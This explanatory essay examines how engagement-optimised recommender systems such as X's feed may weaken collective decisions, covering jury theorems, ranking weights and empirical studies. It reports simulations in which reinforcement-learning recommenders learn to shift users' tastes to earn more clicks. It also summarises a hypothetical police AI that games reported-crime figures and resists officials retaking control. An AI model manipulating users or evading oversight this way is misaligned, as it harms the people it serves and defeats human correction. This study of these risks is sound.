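# How misaligned algorithms can weaken a society's capacity to make collective decisions

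## What collective decisions need and how an algorithm can fail them

A collective decision is a choice that binds a whole group, such as the result of an election, a vote in a legislature or a town's decision to build a flood wall. The group reaches it by gathering information, exchanging reasons and combining its members' judgements. Newspapers, parties, public meetings and neighbours used to gather and pass on most of the information. Machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from data, now do a large part of this. Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos and news items that each user sees, automated filters remove some of what people write, and chatbots answer questions about candidates and laws.

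Algorithms can make a group worse at deciding even if nobody wants that result. Some pursue an objective that differs from what their users or society want, which researchers call misalignment. Others have the right objective but pursue it badly.

The town's decision about the flood wall depends on several things that an algorithm could damage. The townspeople need accurate information about how often the river will rise and what a wall costs. Those who disagree need to hear each other's reasons, since the shopkeeper by the water and the taxpayer on the hill each know things the other does not. The town needs a fair way of combining their judgements, so that the loudest residents don't decide for everyone. And the losing side has to accept the result and pay its share, or a vote for the wall will not get it built. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone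 (2022) call much of this "epistemic processes", meaning how people produce and distribute information and how they use it to evaluate claims and make decisions. They argue that a society's ability to solve its problems depends heavily on these processes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how much a group can gain by voting. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. There are n voters (an odd number, to rule out ties), and each picks the correct answer with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is then

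P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. If each voter is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin, a group of three is right about 57% of the time. A group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and a group of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time.

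In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) call results of this kind the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend democracy by pointing to the quality of its decisions.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is competence, which means that each voter is right more often than not. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. With 101 voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. The second is independence, which means that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If all 101 voters copy their answer from a single source that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time, no more often than one voter alone.

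Real voters read the same news and talk to each other, so their votes are unlikely to be strictly independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and instead prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) add that independence and competence are in tension. Shared evidence and discussion make each voter better informed, but they also make voters more likely to make the same mistakes.

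So societies fell short of the theorem's standard even before recommender systems arrived, but the theorem is still useful for distinguishing two kinds of damage. A system that feeds people falsehoods lowers their competence. One that gives everyone the same slightly wrong answer may leave each person about as competent as before but still remove most of the group's gain from voting.

### Wrong objectives, imperfect performance and misuse

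Engagement-based ranking orders the posts in a feed by how likely each user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. If users came to learn what is going on in their country, this feed has the wrong objective, however well it predicts their clicks. Imperfect performance is a different problem, in which an algorithm has a defensible objective but fails to meet it, as when a moderation filter deletes a lawful post about a vaccine's side effects because the wording resembles a known hoax. Deliberate misuse requires a person with a harmful purpose. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used features of Facebook's feed during its 2016 campaigns to build large groups of like-minded users and then primed them for disinformation.

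The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Better engineering reduces imperfect performance, but it doesn't correct a wrong objective and can make the harm worse, since a system that predicts clicks more accurately gets more of them. The categories overlap in practice. The Russian campaign worked partly because the feed already promoted the sort of material the agency wanted to spread.

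A system is always aligned with somebody. A click-driven feed is aligned with its owner, who built it to sell advertising, but it is misaligned in the sense used here if it does not serve its users and the society they live in. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, point out that testing a product before release can reveal unintended behaviour but will not reveal the broader harm from a system working as intended. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call such harm structural risk, an existing term that separates it from accidents and misuse.

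Algorithms usually get the wrong objective through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. For example, clicks are easy to count, but nobody can measure whether a citizen is well informed every time she looks at her phone. Clarke and Whittlestone illustrate the danger with a hypothetical police force that hands its decisions to AI systems trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls at first because policing improves, but as the systems grow more capable, they find other ways to lower it, such as hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Officials who try to take back control will see reported crime go up, which the training penalises.

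A reasonable proxy can become a bad one when the posts it ranks change. Suppose a post's clicks depend equally on two unrelated qualities, how informative it is and how provocative it is. Each point of information adds one point of value for the reader, and each point of provocation takes away a fifth of a point. If posts vary as much in provocation as in information, choosing them by clicks works tolerably, because an extra point of clicks brings an average of 0.4 points of value. But if posts vary three times as much in provocation as in information, perhaps because writers have noticed what gets clicks, an extra point of clicks lowers the value by an average of 0.08 points. Readers' tastes and the ranking rule haven't changed, but optimising harder for clicks now makes the feed worse.

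The numbers are invented, of course. Whether real feeds resemble the first case or the second is something researchers have to measure.

### Disagreement and polarisation

Condorcet's voters all want the correct answer, but citizens often want different outcomes. The taxpayer on the hill may accept every forecast about the river and still prefer to spend the money on a school. Whittlestone and Clarke expect plenty of reasonable disagreement like this, because some people put total welfare first and others equality, and because the young and the old value privacy differently. They doubt that research or debate can remove it. Where people can't agree on the outcome, Whittlestone and Clarke turn to political theorists who ask whether the process is legitimate, for instance whether it is open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal.

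Disagreement is therefore not a failure in itself. It can also be useful, because opponents have a motive to find each other's mistakes. When everyone in a town thinks alike for the same reason, their votes carry little more information than one person's vote. An algorithm that widens disagreement over flood walls has not necessarily harmed people's ability to decide about them.

Political scientists distinguish ideological polarisation, in which opinions on issues move towards opposite extremes, from affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the other party, regardless of how far apart they are on issues. For example, two neighbours can hold nearly the same views on tax and immigration and still despise each other's party.

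Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They subtract a respondent's rating of the other party from her rating of her own, so someone who gives her own party 70 and the other party 40 has a gap of 30. The gap would grow to 50 if she lowered her rating of the other party to 20 or raised her rating of her own to 90. Because only the first change involves any new hostility, a careful study reports both ratings.

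Affective polarisation seems the more direct danger to collective decisions. People who dislike the other side may stop listening to its reasons or refuse to accept its victories. But a cold rating of the other side on a survey does not show whether people act on that feeling.

### The argument as a chain

The case that algorithms weaken a society's response to shared threats joins several claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

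1. The system changes what people see. Researchers can check this by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.
2. What people see changes their attitudes: their beliefs, their trust in institutions, their dislike of opponents. Experiments can test this by giving randomly chosen users different feeds and surveying them afterwards.
3. Those attitudes change institutions. Legislators compromise less, for example, or governments lose the trust they need to get things done. Here the evidence has to come from voting records, legislation and long-run surveys, because nobody can randomise a parliament.
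4. Weakened institutions respond worse to threats such as pandemics and climate change. The evidence is again observational, mostly comparisons between places and periods.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops*, an essay on the website Tech Policy Press, criticises research that draws conclusions about society, such as the resilience of democracy, from effects on individuals, such as what they read. It also warns against inferring individual behaviour from regional averages. Regions with more internet use may show more political hostility even if the heavy internet users are not the hostile ones.

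Effects also tend to shrink along a chain. Suppose that at each of the four steps, a change of one standard deviation (a unit of spread) in the cause shifts the effect by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a respectable finding in social science. If the effects simply multiply, a change of one standard deviation in the algorithm shifts the final response by 0.3⁴, or less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. The total effect could still be larger for two reasons. First, some effects skip steps. A false rumour about a vaccine, for example, can keep people from getting vaccinated without making anyone more partisan or blocking any law. Second, the effects may not simply multiply, because a society may absorb pressure for a long time and then give way.

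*Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021) centres on the second possibility. Its 17 co-authors, who include biologists and climate researchers, treat human society as one case of collective behaviour, alongside fish schools and bird flocks, in which the properties of the group emerge from how individuals generate and share information. Hendrix (2021), in *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline'*, lists the changes that worry them. Human networks have grown by eight orders of magnitude from the small groups in which people evolved, and their shapes have changed. Information travels fast and almost without loss, whereas in fish schools noise and decay help to stop false alarms from spreading. People have also handed much of their search for information to algorithms that companies design for profit. The co-authors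 expect complex systems under such pressure to hold up for a while and then undergo "catastrophic, sudden, and often irreversible changes" (quoted in a University of Washington release).

That is a claim about complex systems in general, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how it applies to this one. It mainly calls for research, and argues that the study of collective behaviour should become a "crisis discipline", like medicine or conservation biology, in which people must act before they fully understand the system. In a later exchange, *Reply to Cheong and Jones* (Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom, 2021) describes current technologies as built for the "orthogonal" purpose of keeping people online. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a purpose unrelated to public welfare gives no reason to expect good results but doesn't prove that the results will be bad. The reply also opposes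 shrinking social networks hastily, because rapid shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading failure. It concedes that scientists' unusually loud and united advice on COVID-19 failed to move political leaders and public opinion, which counts against the view that better information would be enough.

Clarke and Whittlestone cite concerns that recommendation algorithms already worsen polarisation. They add that, even if nobody means harm, many groups using powerful AI persuasion tools to advance different ideas could splinter the public into separate "epistemic communities" with little dialogue between them. People who know this is happening may then trust every source less, including the good ones. This would weaken cooperation, and Clarke and Whittlestone think that insufficient trust in public health advice was probably behind mask and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19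 pandemic. They also describe benefits, such as machine-learning models that helped to predict the spread of the Zika virus. In their companion chapter, they note that other researchers dispute the link between recommendation engines and polarisation, and that the companies hold the data that could settle the question.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen extend the chain of effects furthest, to existential risk. They take their definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through irreversible collapse or tyranny. An *existential risk factor* may not be such a catastrophe itself, but it makes one more likely or makes people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the standard example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that the effects of present-day AI are also existential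 risk factors. Recommender systems may increase polarisation in the public, and this may spread to elected representatives. If they then refuse to compromise, the deadlocked legislature passes fewer laws against pressing dangers. For pandemics, they add a more direct route through public behaviour, because quarantines, masks and vaccines all depend on people trusting the authorities enough to cooperate.

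The position paper presents its thesis as a hypothesis. It shows that the pathway is possible but doesn't estimate how much risk it creates. Its confidence also varies. An early passage treats extreme polarisation as a well-documented product of AI-driven advertising, while the passage that lays out the chain says recommender systems "may lead to" polarisation. The second wording is the safer starting point.

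### How experts rate the danger

Where measurements are lacking, researchers can survey experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For risks within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm of similar weight, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust.

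False or misleading information came fifth, with a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%) if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and between 5% and 10% if they add pragmatic ones. The category covers systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation, misaligned goals and unreliable performance each have their own category. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 21.6% chose the loss of a shared reality through personalised misinformation and filter bubbles, and 22.1% chose deliberate disinformation and influence.

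These figures show that the worry is common among people who work on AI risk, but they are weaker as forecasts. The highest-ranked risks have nearly the same severity scores, with 3.49 in first place, and the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel consists of risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. They also acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causes of the same level of harm. An expert who feared bad medical advice from chatbots could have entered the same number as one who feared a deadlocked parliament.

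## How feeds rank posts by predicted engagement

Large platforms rank posts by more than clicks. X, formerly Twitter, predicts about twenty reactions to each post it might show a user and combines these predictions into one score. Its "For You" feed, the default view in the app, is the best-documented case, because X is the only major social network to have published any of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

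### From candidate posts to a finished feed

When a user opens a social media app during an election campaign, the software first gathers candidates, the posts it might show her. On X, according to the notes to its code, these come from accounts she follows and from a global pool, where a search program picks posts by accounts she doesn't follow.

A model then predicts what she would do with each candidate post. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists the actions. She might like, reply to, repost, quote or share the post, enlarge a picture, watch most of a video, or follow the author. She might also mark the post "not interested", or mute, block or report its author. The predictions draw on her history, including what she has liked and replied to, how long she lingered and whom she has blocked. The current model is based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI.

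A feed's predictions can also depend on how other people react to a post. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes how fresh data on reactions to a tweet came to dominate the predictions in the 2023 version of the algorithm. The first few minutes after posting therefore strongly influenced who saw the tweet later.

Next, the software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. It also removes some posts and adjusts the scores of others. The code that X released in January 2026 dropped posts more than a day old. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an agency's guide to a later release, reports that posts from accounts a user doesn't follow must pass a check for spam and abuse before they are scored. It also reports that X then reduces those posts' scores by a quarter,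 and lowers the score of a second post by the same author in the same batch.

The feed shows the user the posts with the highest scores first. It adds her reactions to her history, which the model uses the next time it makes predictions for her.

### The scoring formula

The central step fits on one line:

score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, and the sum runs over every action a. P(a | u, p) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a on the post, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists several weights from the 2023 code after an early revision: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile.

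A feed might rank two posts about a town's plan for a flood wall, weighting a like at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5. Post A clearly summarizes the river forecast. The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like it and a 1% chance that she will reply, so its score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. Post B calls everyone who opposes the wall a fool. The model predicts only a 4% chance that she will like it but a 3% chance that she will reply, so its score is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.425. Post B ranks higher in her feed, although she is less than half as likely to like it.

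With a like weighted at 0.5, Post B ranks higher as long as a reply weighs more than 1.5, so the result doesn't depend on the exact weights. The sum has no term for what a reply says, so a furious answer counts as much as a grateful one, and Post B can rank higher even if nobody at the company prefers insults.

By August 2026, according to Foreground Digital, X had cut the weight of a reply to 5 and a profile click to 0, while a like stayed at 0.5 and a repost at 1. Post B still scores higher than Post A under these weights, by 0.17 to 0.10. But the August list also has large negative weights: −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. Post B loses its lead if the user is even 0.2 percentage points more likely to mark it "not interested" than Post A. The formula therefore lowers the scores of posts that people reject outright, but it does much less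 to limit posts that make people angry enough to reply without complaining.

The weights multiply predictions about what one user will do, not counts of what everybody did, so one report doesn't cancel 468 likes even though a report weighs 468 times as much as a like. The weights reflect how rare an action is as well as how much X values it, according to a comment in the code cited by Foreground Digital. Copying a post's link has the highest positive weight, 20, but if a user has a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 10% chance of liking the post, copying adds 0.02 to the score and liking adds 0.05.

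### What X and Meta have disclosed

X has only partly disclosed how it ranks posts. In the first version of its ranking code, published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75. Social Media Today notes that this release was partial and that Musk did not keep his promise of regular updates. When X published new code in January 2026, it withheld the weights given to each type of engagement "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and that nobody could use it for a real audit.

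The August 2026 release included the weights and the details of the filters, and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. Users who post regularly can also download a file showing whether X has put labels on their posts that limit who sees them.

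X keeps changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick compares successive releases and finds that by December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen from −43.2 to −55.72. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and its code describes a step that ignores predicted replies when ranking those posts. Mick could not confirm that this step was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

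Even a complete formula would leave much unknown, because the ranking depends mostly on the model that makes the predictions. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget, in discussing the January release, that a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers take into account. Outsiders also cannot verify that the live site runs the published code.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its ranking systems in general terms on public pages it calls system cards, but it has released no comparable code. To learn what its feeds favour, researchers have to compare the posts people see. The two main audits of X also used this method.

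### What people react to and what they say they want

Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which people show through their behaviour, from *stated preferences*, which they report when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences, which can differ from stated ones. For example, a driver who slows down to stare at a crash would not ask for a route with more crashes on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* praises the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out how long a user pauses over a tweet, on the grounds that counting pauses would reward trashy material that people can't help looking at. X's August 2026 list does include viewing time, with a weight of 0.004.

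Stated preferences also have faults. People may tell a researcher that they want sober policy coverage because it sounds good, and then never read any. A gap between what people say they want and what they react to shows that a platform can't treat a reaction as a request for more of the same, but it doesn't prove that the stated preference is the true one.

The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished between posts that tend to draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also considered the balance of perspectives across their feeds as a whole. A formula that scores each post separately has trouble accounting for that balance, because ten posts from one party may each be worth reading but together give a poor picture of an election.

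### What engagement ranking promotes

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with its chronological feed, without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 active users in the United States, who took part a total of 1,730 times. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown the user and the first ten from the user's chronological feed. Users then answered questions about the tweets from both sets, shown in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also reported whether it attacked the author's opponents and how they felt about each side after reading it.

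The table shows how much the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations. A positive number means the algorithm's selection had more of the quality.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
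| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about her own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. These differences are moderate, and people who follow political accounts see plenty of anger and hostility even in a chronological feed.

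The last two rows matter most for the question of misalignment. Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than a chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones the chronological feed would have shown them.

Twitter's engagement-based algorithm increased the share of political tweets from both the reader's own side and the other side. Their shares rose from 48% and 11% in the chronological feed to 50% and 16%, mostly at the expense of moderate tweets. A society needs its opposing sides to hear each other, but at least some of this extra contact was unhelpful, because readers thought worse of the other side after reading the tweets the algorithm chose.

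The political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, except that left-leaning users showed no significant change in how they felt about their own side. Milli and colleagues registered their analysis in advance. Their findings held after they corrected for having tested 26 outcomes, and were similar when they replaced the readers' labels for the tweets with labels from GPT-4, a language model.

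This experiment has several limits. The participants were younger than the national average, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 41% in a large national election survey. They reacted to one tweet at a time, so the results don't show lasting changes in attitude. The chronological feed also only approximates a world without the algorithm. If writers have learned to produce tweets that rank highly, those tweets appear in both feeds, and the comparison understates the algorithm's long-run effect. Finally, the algorithmic feed could include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow and the chronological feed could not, so the results don't show how much of the anger comes from the ranking weights and how much from the choice of tweets to rank.

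### Feeds and their users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a different kind of stated preference by asking people what they care about in life. As Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes, 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they chose to follow. The users also completed a survey of 19 values, from humility to hedonism, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The researchers then scored the posts for the same values and compared each feed with its user's survey results.

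Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. This happened because users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, says people engage with posts "sometimes because we're angry", and the platform wrongly treats that engagement as a desire for more.

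The mismatch was uneven. The researchers write in an article carried by Stuff that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people who call themselves Democrats got more of the provocative material, for reasons that remain unclear. The first finding may partly explain the second, because if Democrats on average give less weight to tradition and order, a feed that promoted posts about those values to everyone would fit Democrats worse, even if it treated both parties alike. The pattern could also come from a ranking that learned what makes each user angry, which would require a different fix.

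People tend to follow accounts they agree with, so almost any system that adds posts by strangers would match their values less closely than the Following feed does. Some of the measured gap could come from this wider pool of posts, as in the Twitter experiment. Encountering opposing values can also be useful. The concern is posts chosen because they provoke people, and a values score alone can't distinguish those from posts that challenge their views.

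X disputes how far the findings still apply. *Stanford Study*, a news summary, reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has claimed the platform has since reduced recommendations that make people angry.

### The case for engagement

Engagement does track real interest to some degree. The participants in the Twitter experiment liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the chronological one overall, despite its unpopular political tweets. It presumably did better on their hobbies, jobs and friends, where people seldom reply out of fury. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 5,000 American users in 2023, in which a switch from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased engagement over seven weeks. (It also shifted some political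 opinions.)

More use is weak evidence of more satisfaction, though, because the dispute is over whether use measures satisfaction. Milli and colleagues find it notable that users preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, even though the algorithm has a large effect on how long people stay.

The stronger argument for using engagement is practical, because platforms get engagement data from every user at almost no cost, while surveys are expensive and reach few people. For this reason, Milli and colleagues suggest using smaller amounts of survey data to help interpret engagement rather than dropping it. Some engagement is also close to a stated preference, such as pressing "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute approves of the high weight that the 2023 formula gave to such feedback because it lets people train their feed to leave out what they don't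 want.

X's engineers evidently doubt that every reaction is a good sign. Besides the labels for posts written to attract replies, Mick found a rule that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, including any with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. In the code, this is labeled "negativity". The rule had been written but was inactive in early December 2026.

### Giving people what they say they want

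If engagement is a poor proxy in politics, a platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people set weights on their own values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

Milli and colleagues used tweets they had already collected to test a simple way of ranking posts by what users wanted to see. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, sad, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one.

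Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People objected to insults mainly when their own side was the target. So a feed can serve each user's stated wishes better and still leave people on opposing sides hearing less from each other. Stanford HAI reports the same concern about a browser extension that Epstein and colleagues built, saying that re-ranking feeds by users' values could end up echoing people's tastes.

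The result comes from an exploratory analysis of a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The trade-off also became much milder when Milli and colleagues changed how they ranked the many tweets with tied scores, which they had first ordered at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, users got just as much of what they had asked for, with far less divisive material and no shift towards tweets from their own side.

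## How ranking systems change their users and contributors

A user's tastes and the supply of posts can both change over months, though a ranking formula treats them as fixed. What people read affects what they like, and writers notice which of their posts reach an audience. The ranking model then learns from the new clicks and chooses among the new posts, so each change can reinforce itself.

### When it pays to change the user

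Suppose a news app can show a user either items that mix several viewpoints or one-sided items. The mixed items get an average of 0.5 clicks each. The first ten one-sided items get only 0.4 clicks each, but they shift her taste, and every one-sided item after them gets 0.7. Over N items, where N is at least ten, the mixed items get 0.5N clicks and the one-sided items get 4 + 0.7(N − 10), or 0.7N − 3. At 15 items, both totals are 7.5 clicks. Over 30 items, the one-sided items get 18 clicks and the mixed items get 15. Over 100 items, the totals are 67 and 50.

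A system that maximises only the next click never shifts this user, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, but one that maximises clicks over more than 15 items gets more clicks by shifting her. Nobody has to program this strategy, because reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and keeps the ones that raise its total reward over time, can find it.

Engineers often use a discount factor, γ, instead of a fixed number of items, so that each click counts γ times as much as one a step earlier. If the items never run out, shifting the user produces a higher discounted total of clicks when 0.4 + 0.3γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.5, which happens when γ is above about 0.9.

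An increase in a reader's clicks doesn't prove that anyone has harmed her. The same increase could come from reading ten dry articles on river engineering that leave her with a lasting interest in flood walls. Any test for manipulation therefore needs some standard besides engagement.

### Two simulations

The early evidence for this loop comes from simulated users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) defines the problem by comparing a system trained where recommendations can change what users like with one trained where they can't, with training otherwise identical. The first system exploits "user tampering", regardless of intent, if it would make a different recommendation from the second in at least one situation.

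They then built a simulation to test whether this happens. The software recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for every click. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Whenever a partisan user gets a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking her own side's posts tends to rise, up to a maximum of 75%. The software has access only to a running count of recommendations and clicks for each source, not to these probabilities. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

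The trained system went through three phases with left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing material, and the users' clicks showed their leanings. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often than at the start. With right-wing users, the pattern was reversed. The centrist user, whose tastes could not be changed by recommendations in the simulation, mostly got centrist posts. The same phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in the system's training.

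Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation themselves. They based it on field research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan, and they call their version greatly simplified. The experiment therefore shows that a learning system will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not whether real users respond this way or how strongly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained system with a crude rule that makes the first third of its recommendations at random and then sticks to whichever source has received the most clicks. The two earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. But the result also suggests that a platform might lose little engagement by ruling out the polarising strategy.

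One way to keep a ranking system from changing a user's tastes to get more clicks would be to reward it for the clicks that a model of her original tastes predicts. Changing her tastes would then not increase its reward. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if she develops an interest in politics on her own, her feed will still be based on her old tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a standard that lets people change. Their method has three steps:

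1. Train a model on records of what users were offered and what they chose, so that it estimates each user's current tastes and how they move.
2. Before releasing a new recommender, run it on this model to forecast where it would take people's tastes.
3. Compare the forecast with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers have some reason to trust. Their main candidate is the way tastes would drift if the user got random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender at all.

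The comparison uses a simple score:

D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − sₜ · xₜ]

Here xₜ describes the item the user picks at time t, uₜ her tastes under the recommender, and sₜ the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. Each product gives the value of the item to a person with those tastes, and E is an average over the possible outcomes. If she picks an item worth 0.7 under her actual tastes and 0.2 under the tastes she would have had, it adds 0.5 to D. An item worth 0.7 under both sets of tastes adds nothing. A high D means she enjoys her feed mainly because the feed has changed her tastes.

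In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' tastes towards a single spot, while tastes under random recommendations stayed spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On their measure for rating recommenders, the one trained for long-run engagement did 35% worse than a "myopic" one, which considers only the user's immediate response. The myopic one did 40% worse than a system penalised for unsafe shifts in users' tastes, which still drew engagement.

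A ranking system that optimizes only for immediate reactions has no incentive to change its users, but it can still change them. If the item that gets the most clicks today also alters a user's taste, the system will alter that taste by accident. This applies to X, whose published formula scores each post only by the reactions expected to that post.

A random feed is an odd model of natural life, and Carroll and colleagues offer it only as an approximation. They accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe preference shifts can be complete. They tested it on simulated users, whose behaviour came from an existing model of how preferences change. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

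### Lasting changes on X

Better evidence that a working feed changes its users comes from a 2023 experiment on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching people to the algorithmic feed shifted some of their political opinions. Switching people away from it had no comparable effect, as Science Media Centre Spain reports. If the algorithm influenced people only through the posts they were currently seeing, removing it should have moved opinions at least partly in the opposite direction.

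This is probably because people follow new accounts while using the algorithmic feed and keep following them afterwards. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) describes recommendation systems as "engines of network formation" for this reason. It adds that the feed seems to affect which issues people think are important and how they interpret events, but not which party they identify with.

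This is evidence of lasting change, but it doesn't show that X gained clicks because its users had changed, or that its software had learned to change them for that purpose. The results would fit equally well with an accidental shift of the sort a myopic system produces. The argument that the incentive exists still depends on the arithmetic and the simulations.

### How writers learn what travels

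The other loop runs through the people who post. It needs no long-horizon software, only writers who notice what does well.

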